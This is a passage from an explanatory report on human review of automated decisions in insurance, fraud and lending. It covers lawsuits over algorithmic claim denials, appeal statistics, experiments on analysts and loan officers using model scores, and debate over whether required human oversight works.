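Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023, and the court let part of the case continue in March 2025. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes Cigna as still fighting the case in 2026. No court has found that the doctors' review was unlawful. But if the reported speed is right, requiring a doctor to make the decision would do little by itself, since a doctor approved every refusal. Signing refusals in batches is harder to reconcile with Arizona's requirement for individual review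 and independent judgement.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, is about how long patients stay in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The company's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that its nH Predict algorithm had in effect replaced doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says that the algorithm only guides its staff and doesn't make coverage decisions.

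HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average, a reviewer could still extend one patient's stay, but she would have to shorten another's to compensate. Such a target gives reviewers a strong reason to agree with the system, even if they have formal authority to overrule it.

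The complaint also alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The lawsuit bases its claim of a "90% error rate" on the first figure, and social media posts have repeated the claim. Patients would have appealed only about two of every 1,000 refusals, so the 90% figure provides almost no evidence of how many of the rest were wrong.

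In February 2025, the judge ruled that federal law did not block the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about who would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. The case moved towards class certification over the summer, but HEALTH CARE un-covered reports no decision on whether other patients can join it as a class. The rulings so far have not decided whether UnitedHealth's refusals were wrong. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

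### When the review itself is the harm

Policyholders can also complain about human involvement in their claims. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Chicago in December 2022, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's automated screening subjects Black customers' claims to more checks, so that they face more paperwork and longer waits than white customers. They rely partly on a survey of about 800 policyholders. State Farm denies discriminating.

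In September 2023, the judge dismissed parts of the case but let a disparate-impact claim continue under the Fair Housing Act, which mortgage applicants can also use. She decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

A regulator who looked only at refusals could miss this kind of harm. Suppose an insurer sends 10% of white customers' claims and 15% of Black customers' claims to handlers, who refuse one in 20 of those they see. The refusal rates are 0.5% and 0.75%, a gap of 0.25 percentage points, but the share of claims delayed by review differs by five points. A law requiring a person to make every refusal would change nothing here, because handlers already do. The insurer would have to test its referral rule, as a lender's auditor would.

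### How often appeals succeed

The results of review on request, which insurers call an appeal, vary widely between parts of US health insurance. The table combines KFF's figures for Medicare and the marketplaces with those from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general on requests for skilled nursing facilities. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay.

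| Requests or claims | Refused | Refusals appealed | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |

Appeal success rates also vary by insurer and type of care. In Medicare Advantage, 51.0% of appeals against Kaiser's decisions succeeded, compared with 95.5% of those against Centene's. MedCity News (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals, 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 95% for nursing facilities.

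At naviHealth, which handled half of all the nursing facility requests, the reversal rate was 97%. It refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves. HHS OIG questions whether insurers train and supervise such contractors properly. These figures don't show whether nH Predict's estimates are accurate, because they concern admission to a facility, while Lokken's complaint is about how long a patient can stay.

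An insurer can profit from refusing care even if it loses nearly every appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives an average payment of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay in traditional Medicare. At that rate, if an insurer refused 1,000 stays and patients appealed 180 and won 171, it would pay about $2.7 million for the 171 stays and avoid paying about $13.3 million for the other 829, less whatever it spent on care at home or on patients who returned to hospital.

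### What a reversal rate leaves unknown

Nobody has re-examined the other 820 refusals in that example, so the 95% reversal rate does not show how many of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the share could be anywhere from 17.1%, if the other 820 were all correct, to 99.1%, if they were all wrong.

Patients and their doctors presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they appeal are probably wrong more often than the average refusal. But many people with strong cases don't appeal because they are ill or don't know they can. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor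 supplied later.

A low reversal rate likewise does not show whether the refusals that nobody appealed were correct. The insurer also decides the first appeal itself, so it may repeat its mistake. Patients with HealthCare.gov plans took only about 4% of their failed appeals to an outside reviewer.

Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, and independent experts to judge them from the full files. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 large insurers. From the refusals they issued in the first week of June 2019, the inspector general drew 250 prior authorization requests and 250 payment claims, of which 430 were eligible for the study. Coding experts checked them against Medicare's rules. If a case depended on medical need, a physician read the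 records, and a refusal counted as medically wrong only if a panel of three physicians agreed.

| Type of refusal | Met the rules and should probably have succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Met the rules and reversed within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 13.3% | 8.9% to 19.3% | 2.8% |
| Payment | 18.1% | 11.7% to 26.8% | 6.3% |

The estimate of 13.3% is far below the reversal rates on appeal but still indicates a serious problem. It projects to 1,631 prior authorization requests wrongly refused in a single week. Three months later, only about a fifth of those refusals had been reversed. In the sample, every appeal against a wrong refusal of prior authorization succeeded.

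The study can also help explain the high reversal rates. According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 60 in every 1,000 refusals. The random sample suggests that in only about 28 of every 1,000 refusals, the request met the rules from the start and the insurer reversed its decision within three months. Many of the other reversals may have followed new documents. The comparison is rough, because some reversals could have come after three months and the two sources cover somewhat different insurers and periods.

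The 13.3% may include refusals that were allowed. Insurers often refused requests under their own clinical criteria, for example by requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to tell whether this was allowed. For coverage from 2024, a federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare. The rate could be lower now as a result, or higher if insurers' use of software has added mistakes.

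Clinical staff reviewed the prior authorization requests in the study, but this did not prevent these refusals. Most of the wrong payment refusals came from human mistakes in manual reviews or from faulty software. In one case, a reviewer overlooked an approval already in the file and refused to pay $336 for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. In another, a programming mistake stopped the system from sending claims to staff for a manual check, and the insurer found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

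Neither the appeal figures nor the random sample compares refusals that software recommended with those that people made unaided. An insurer or regulator could make this comparison by recording how each case was decided and sampling the two groups separately. If the true error rates were 13% and 18%, it would need about 820 refusals from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to compare similar cases, because software may handle the simpler ones. It would need to sample approved claims as well to find out how many invalid claims each route lets through.

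## How well reviewers catch wrong decisions

The US inspector general found wrong refusals among requests that clinical staff had already reviewed. Laws that require human review before a refusal are based on the assumption that reviewers will catch most such mistakes. Researchers can test this assumption by giving fraud analysts and loan officers past cases whose outcomes are known.

### Measuring a reviewer

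A bank can record how often a reviewer overrides the model and how long she takes over each case. To judge whether she improves decisions, it also needs to know what share of the model's errors she corrects and what share of its correct decisions she wrongly overrides.

Suppose a model recommends blocking 1,000 transfers of £500 each, and 60 of them are legitimate. Two analysts each receive all 1,000 and release 50. One chooses by reading the files carefully, and the other picks at random.

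| | Careful analyst | Random analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors corrected | 45 of 60 (75%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 5 of 940 (0.5%) | 47 of 940 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 104 |

Without any review there would have been 60 wrong decisions, so the random analyst makes the results worse. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two analysts apart.

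Even the careful analyst loses the bank money at the prices used earlier. She saves it £2,250 by releasing genuine transfers, at £50 each, but the five frauds she releases cost it £2,500. To break even on refusals, she would need to be right in ten out of eleven overrides. If the £150 that a wrong refusal costs the customer also counts, her overrides save a net £6,500, which is more than the £5,000 cost of 1,000 reviews.

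Analysts can be wrong more often when they override the model's approvals than when they override its refusals. Stopping a fraud saves £500 and stopping a genuine transfer costs £50, so an analyst who overrides approvals breaks even by being right one time in eleven. A bank should therefore measure overrides of approvals and refusals separately.

### Fraud analysts with and without a score

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on past orders from an online retailer, all from its review band. The analysts judged 200 orders from the details alone and another 200 with the model's score. They then judged 900 with the score and an explanation listing the six factors that contributed most to the score. The researchers used three tools to produce the explanations.

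Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a second experiment with the same analysts and retailer. They used 500 orders for each condition and let the analysts escalate cases to a senior colleague, as they normally could. They also kept the review band's real fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had used a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent.

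| Experiment and information shown | Frauds caught | Genuine orders refused | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus: order details only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Jesus: details and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Jesus: details, score and explanation | 25.6% to 31.1% | 10.1% to 12.7% | 43.0 to 50.3 seconds |
| Amarasinghe: order details only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 seconds |
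| Amarasinghe: details and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 seconds |
| Amarasinghe: details, score and explanation | 38.4% to 40.5% | 8.0% to 12.1% | 57.7 to 67.3 seconds |

These analysts were much less accurate than the invented analyst in the bank example. If she matched the best result in the table (49.3% of fraud caught, 12.0% of legitimate orders wrongly rejected), her review band for a £500 transfer would shrink from 1.9%–28.8% to 4.4%–13.1%. If she matched the worst (25.0% and 19.6%), a review would remove at most £2.47 of expected loss, so a £5 review would never be worthwhile. But these orders were hard for the model to classify, and the analysts might do better on easier cases.

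The score lowered analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51% in the first experiment, a difference that was significant only at the 10% level, but raised it from 76.6% to 82.2% in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate affected the first result, because analysts who expect few frauds may judge badly when half the orders are fraudulent. In both experiments the analysts saw the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes. With only three analysts, neither experiment provides much evidence about fraud teams in general.

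The score did make the analysts faster in both experiments, by 25% and 35%. Much of the 35% gain came from a drop in escalations, from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%. The researchers counted each escalation as ten minutes, so the drop would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of what the analysts contributed. In the second experiment, approving every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were. But Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value, and a wrong refusal as a loss of 0.8 times its value. By this measure, the analysts who saw the score lost 8.9% of the possible revenue. Approving everything would have lost about 13%, assuming fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value.

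Explanations slowed the analysts in the second experiment without significantly improving their decisions. Explanations that used irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address, led to similar results. Yet real explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision for 24% of orders when they saw only the score, and for 36% with one of the explanation tools. Analysts could therefore tell a bank that a new tool helps them even if it doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

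### Loan decisions with a recommendation

Reviewers may also be expected to stop a model from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, using 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

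In the banking version, the applicants were people who had earlier received a small loan that tripled in value and had decided how much to give back. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned. Some bankers chose without help, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

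Across both professions, participants who chose unaided favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair model, while those using the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so knowing that a model might discriminate did not lead them to correct it.

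Participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. The discriminatory model influenced participants even though they ignored much of its useful advice. The task was simpler than underwriting because participants saw six characteristics of each applicant and had no documents to check.

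In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that professional lenders also made too little use of good advice. In their experiment, 150 loan specialists assessed simplified versions of real applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Their accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points when they saw the model's estimated probability, and by 6 points when they saw only whether that estimate was above 50%. Decisions also took about 7% less time with the simpler advice than with the full estimate.

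The less detailed signal helped because specialists gave the model too little weight. If the model estimates a 60% chance of repayment, a specialist who distrusts it may refuse the loan, even though approval is more likely to be correct. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell this applicant from one with a 95% chance, so she is more likely to approve both.

In this experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. The yes/no signal closed 40% of the gap between their accuracy and the best possible result, so following the model every time would have raised their accuracy by about another 6 points. A lender has little reason to employ reviewers who add no information. A yes/no signal could do harm when an underwriter has called the applicant's employer or seen new payslips, because she needs to know whether the model's estimate was 51% or 99% to decide how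 much her evidence should change it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who sees a high fraud score first may look for evidence that supports it and stop when she finds some. An unfamiliar delivery address looks suspicious beside a score of 90%, but without the score she might have assumed the order was a gift. Automation bias can arise in this way even when she reads the whole file.

Errors are also rare among the cases a reviewer sees. In the earlier fraud example, 7.4% of alerts were frauds, so an analyst who released every payment without reading the alert would be right 92.6% of the time. After a week of false alarms, releasing the next payment seems reasonable. An underwriter who reviews automatic refusals, most of which are correct, may learn to confirm them in the same way.

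Time pressure makes it harder for reviewers to catch wrong decisions. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has said overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review. An underwriter with a target of 60 files a day has about seven minutes for each. If she spends 20 minutes checking an employer to correct one possible mistake, she uses the time meant for nearly three files.

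A reviewer never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, because repayment is only observed for approved loans (the "selective labels" problem). Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who complained about the lack of feedback on their own decisions and the model's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model.

Confirming a refusal is safer for a reviewer's career than overriding it, because only an override can lead to a visible default. The staff targets alleged in the UnitedHealth case would also penalize reviewers directly for disagreeing with the automated decision. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so some reviewers may follow a policy they consider unfair even without a penalty.

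The EU's AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers neglects the design of systems and the setting in which people use them. A warning on the screen doesn't change how much time an underwriter has or whether she is blamed, since her employer controls both.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost

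In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025), 720 loan officers in Egypt reviewed past applications for small-business loans with randomly assigned names. Officers approved the same application 6.2% more often under a man's name. The gap was 14.7% for loans that had later defaulted and 1.2% for repaid loans, so the bias was mainly leniency towards risky applications under men's names.

All officers received a bonus for approving a loan that had been repaid or refusing one that had defaulted, and a penalty for the opposite. Larger bonuses and penalties eliminated the gender gap, though officers spent longer on each application. Showing officers their results on a test for unconscious bias had no clear effect by itself. Jung roughly estimates that the higher pay could raise the bank's yearly profit by $64 million after the cost of the bonuses.

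A lender can't fully copy this scheme in daily work, because it would never know which refused applicants would have defaulted. Jung could reward correct refusals only because every application came from a loan already made. A lender could do something similar by mixing old loans into its underwriters' queue and paying the underwriters for accuracy on those loans.

Old loans would also serve as planted test cases. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. If a reviewer catches about 80% of planted errors, a lender needs to plant about 60 to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. If she reviews 100 files a day and two of them are planted errors, this takes 30 working days and 2% of her time. The lender must also plant correct decisions to see how many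 she wrongly changes. If it plants errors much more often than they really occur, she may become more alert than usual, which would make her catch rate look too high.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before seeing the score. The fraud experiments didn't test this sequence, because analysts saw each order either with or without the score. They do suggest how much time it might add, since judging without the score took 15 seconds longer per order in one experiment and 28 seconds longer in the other. The lender could at least compare each provisional decision with the final one to find out whether the score corrects more of its reviewers' mistakes than it causes.

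In a blind second review, a colleague judges the file without knowing the first decision. Suppose the bank sends every £500 transfer with a 9.1% chance of fraud to two analysts and stops the transfer if either objects. If their mistakes are independent, they miss 4% of frauds, compared with 20% for one analyst alone, but they stop 9.75% of genuine transfers instead of 5%. The average cost per transfer, including the second £5 fee, falls from £16.36 to £16.25. That 11p saving would disappear if the analysts tended to make the same mistakes. Second reviews are therefore more useful on a sample of cases, to find reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's. The ICO also expects firms to be able to re-review decisions if one reviewer gets them wrong.

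| Remedy | Evidence from credit or fraud decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the score | No significant gain in the fraud experiments | 6 to 16 seconds more per order in the second experiment |
| Yes/no signal instead of a probability | 4 points more accurate | None; decisions were 7% faster |
| Higher pay for correct decisions | Eliminated the gender gap | Larger bonuses and longer reviews |
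| Judging before seeing the score | Indirect and mixed | 15 to 28 seconds more per order |
| Planted test cases | ICO option, untested in these experiments | 2% of reviewers' time at two per 100 files |
| Blind second reviews | Untested in these experiments | 5% more review time for one file in 20 |
| Feedback on results | Untested in these experiments | Following up approved and audited cases |

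In the field experiment that ASU News reported, encouraging loan officers to question the model also helped. This seems to conflict with the result for the yes/no signal, which helped by making specialists agree with the model more often. The better remedy for a lender probably depends on whether its officers know something the model doesn't.

Reviewers can use such knowledge only if they have the authority to act on it. The ICO expects them to be independent and able to influence senior decisions. In the Credit2B experiment described earlier, the closest test in lending, suppliers who could adjust a recommended credit line did better with customers who had thin public records. There is less trial evidence for giving reviewers feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and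 possible biases, but Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment didn't test the effect.

### When a language model prepares the file

Some reviewers now read text written by a language model instead of a list of factors. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in use for finding money mules. It gives analysts a short explanation of why an account looks suspicious, with warning signs and references to the evidence. The analysts reported that this reduced their mental effort and let them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a system that also recommends what to do with a money-laundering alert. Each recommendation includes the evidence for it, how uncertain it is and any missing facts that would change it. Investigators remain accountable for the outcome.

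*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts the reports firms send to the authorities about suspected money laundering. Six experienced investigators rated the system's drafts at 70% for completeness and estimated a time saving of 61%. The time estimate may be right, but neither figure shows whether investigators notice what is missing from a draft. The fraud analysts who felt more confident after reading explanations were no more accurate.

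Reviewers may also find fluent text harder to question than a number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that the fluency and persuasiveness of language models can strengthen automation bias. A reviewer can see from a score of 9% that the outcome is uncertain, but a well-written paragraph about the same customer may give no sign of uncertainty and may mix correct facts with a mistaken inference.

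A second round of Jung's experiment tested the effect on loan decisions. Officers judged new applications in three groups. The first could read recommendations from a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which gave two reasons for each. The second could also ask the chatbot questions, and the third had no AI help. Both groups with recommendations made better decisions than the third, but being able to ask questions didn't improve them further.

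Talking to the chatbot may even have allowed the officers' own bias to affect decisions again. When the chatbot wrongly recommended approving a loan that had defaulted, officers who could talk to it followed the advice more often if the applicant had a man's name. They asked more questions about applicants with women's names. Jung found no such pattern among officers who could only read the advice. Because these officers asked questions selectively, a log full of questions to the chatbot may not be evidence of careful review.

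A language model's effect on human involvement depends on what it does. If an underwriter reads the file and decides before a model drafts the letter, she has made her own judgement. If the model selects the facts she reads, it can determine the outcome before she sees the case. For example, if it leaves out an applicant's regular bonus, she could have full authority to approve the loan and still see no reason to do so.

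Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of wrong refusals when she spends ten minutes on the full file. A summary cuts this to four minutes but omits the decisive evidence in 30% of wrong refusals, so she corrects 56%. If one refusal in ten is wrong, she corrects eight errors in 100 full files, or 14 in the 250 summaries she can read in the same time. A bank with a long queue of unreviewed cases could therefore help more customers by using summaries. But if the law requires a person to review every refusal, there are no extra cases to reach, so summaries save staff time but make each wrong refusal less likely to be corrected.

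The legal test of meaningful involvement covers a reviewer's authority, competence, time and information, and doesn't rule out summaries. A reviewer who relies on a summary should be able to open the original documents, and the bank should check whether she does so when it matters. It can test this by removing an important fact from some summaries of old files and counting how often she finds the missing fact. Where the model also recommends a decision, the bank can compare her accuracy with that of the model alone. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su (2025) registered a trial to compare loan officers using an AI assistant with the assistant alone and with officers alone.

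### Does required review protect flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies assume. He thinks the policies can also do harm. Because a person appears to be in control, an agency can adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have to justify. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who failed to stop it.

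If a model penalises applicants from certain colleges, as the Massachusetts attorney general alleged of Earnest's, an underwriter can override a few individual refusals, but the rule still affects everyone else. Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the system.

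Green's argument is about governments, and private lenders have no equivalent public approval process. But a financial supervisor could ask lenders for the same evidence. Before claiming that its underwriters protect applicants from the model's mistakes, a lender would have to show how many of those mistakes the underwriters correct and how many correct decisions they overturn.

Other researchers accept much of the criticism but want to keep human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He proposes designing their role on the assumption that they may fail, much as democracies place checks on officials. Planted cases and blind second reviews fit this approach because neither relies on the reviewer's good intentions. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also calls oversight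 a necessary safeguard but criticises current assumptions about people's judgement and their access to the relevant facts.

*Better together* defends human oversight for its accountability and empathy, which it treats as parts of fairness, rather than for its accuracy. A refused applicant may value an explanation from someone who has listened to her, even if the refusal stands. But an underwriter who confirms a refusal in 40 seconds without speaking to the applicant offers no empathy and little accountability, so this defence supports offering a conversation on request more strongly than it supports silently checking every file.

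Green's evidence also doesn't show that removing the reviewer would make a lender more careful. US federal law already allows lenders to refuse applicants automatically, and many would presumably keep using the same model with fewer staff. His objection is strongest where a firm treats having a reviewer as a reason not to test the model, and weaker where the firm records the reviewer's corrections and uses them to fix the model.
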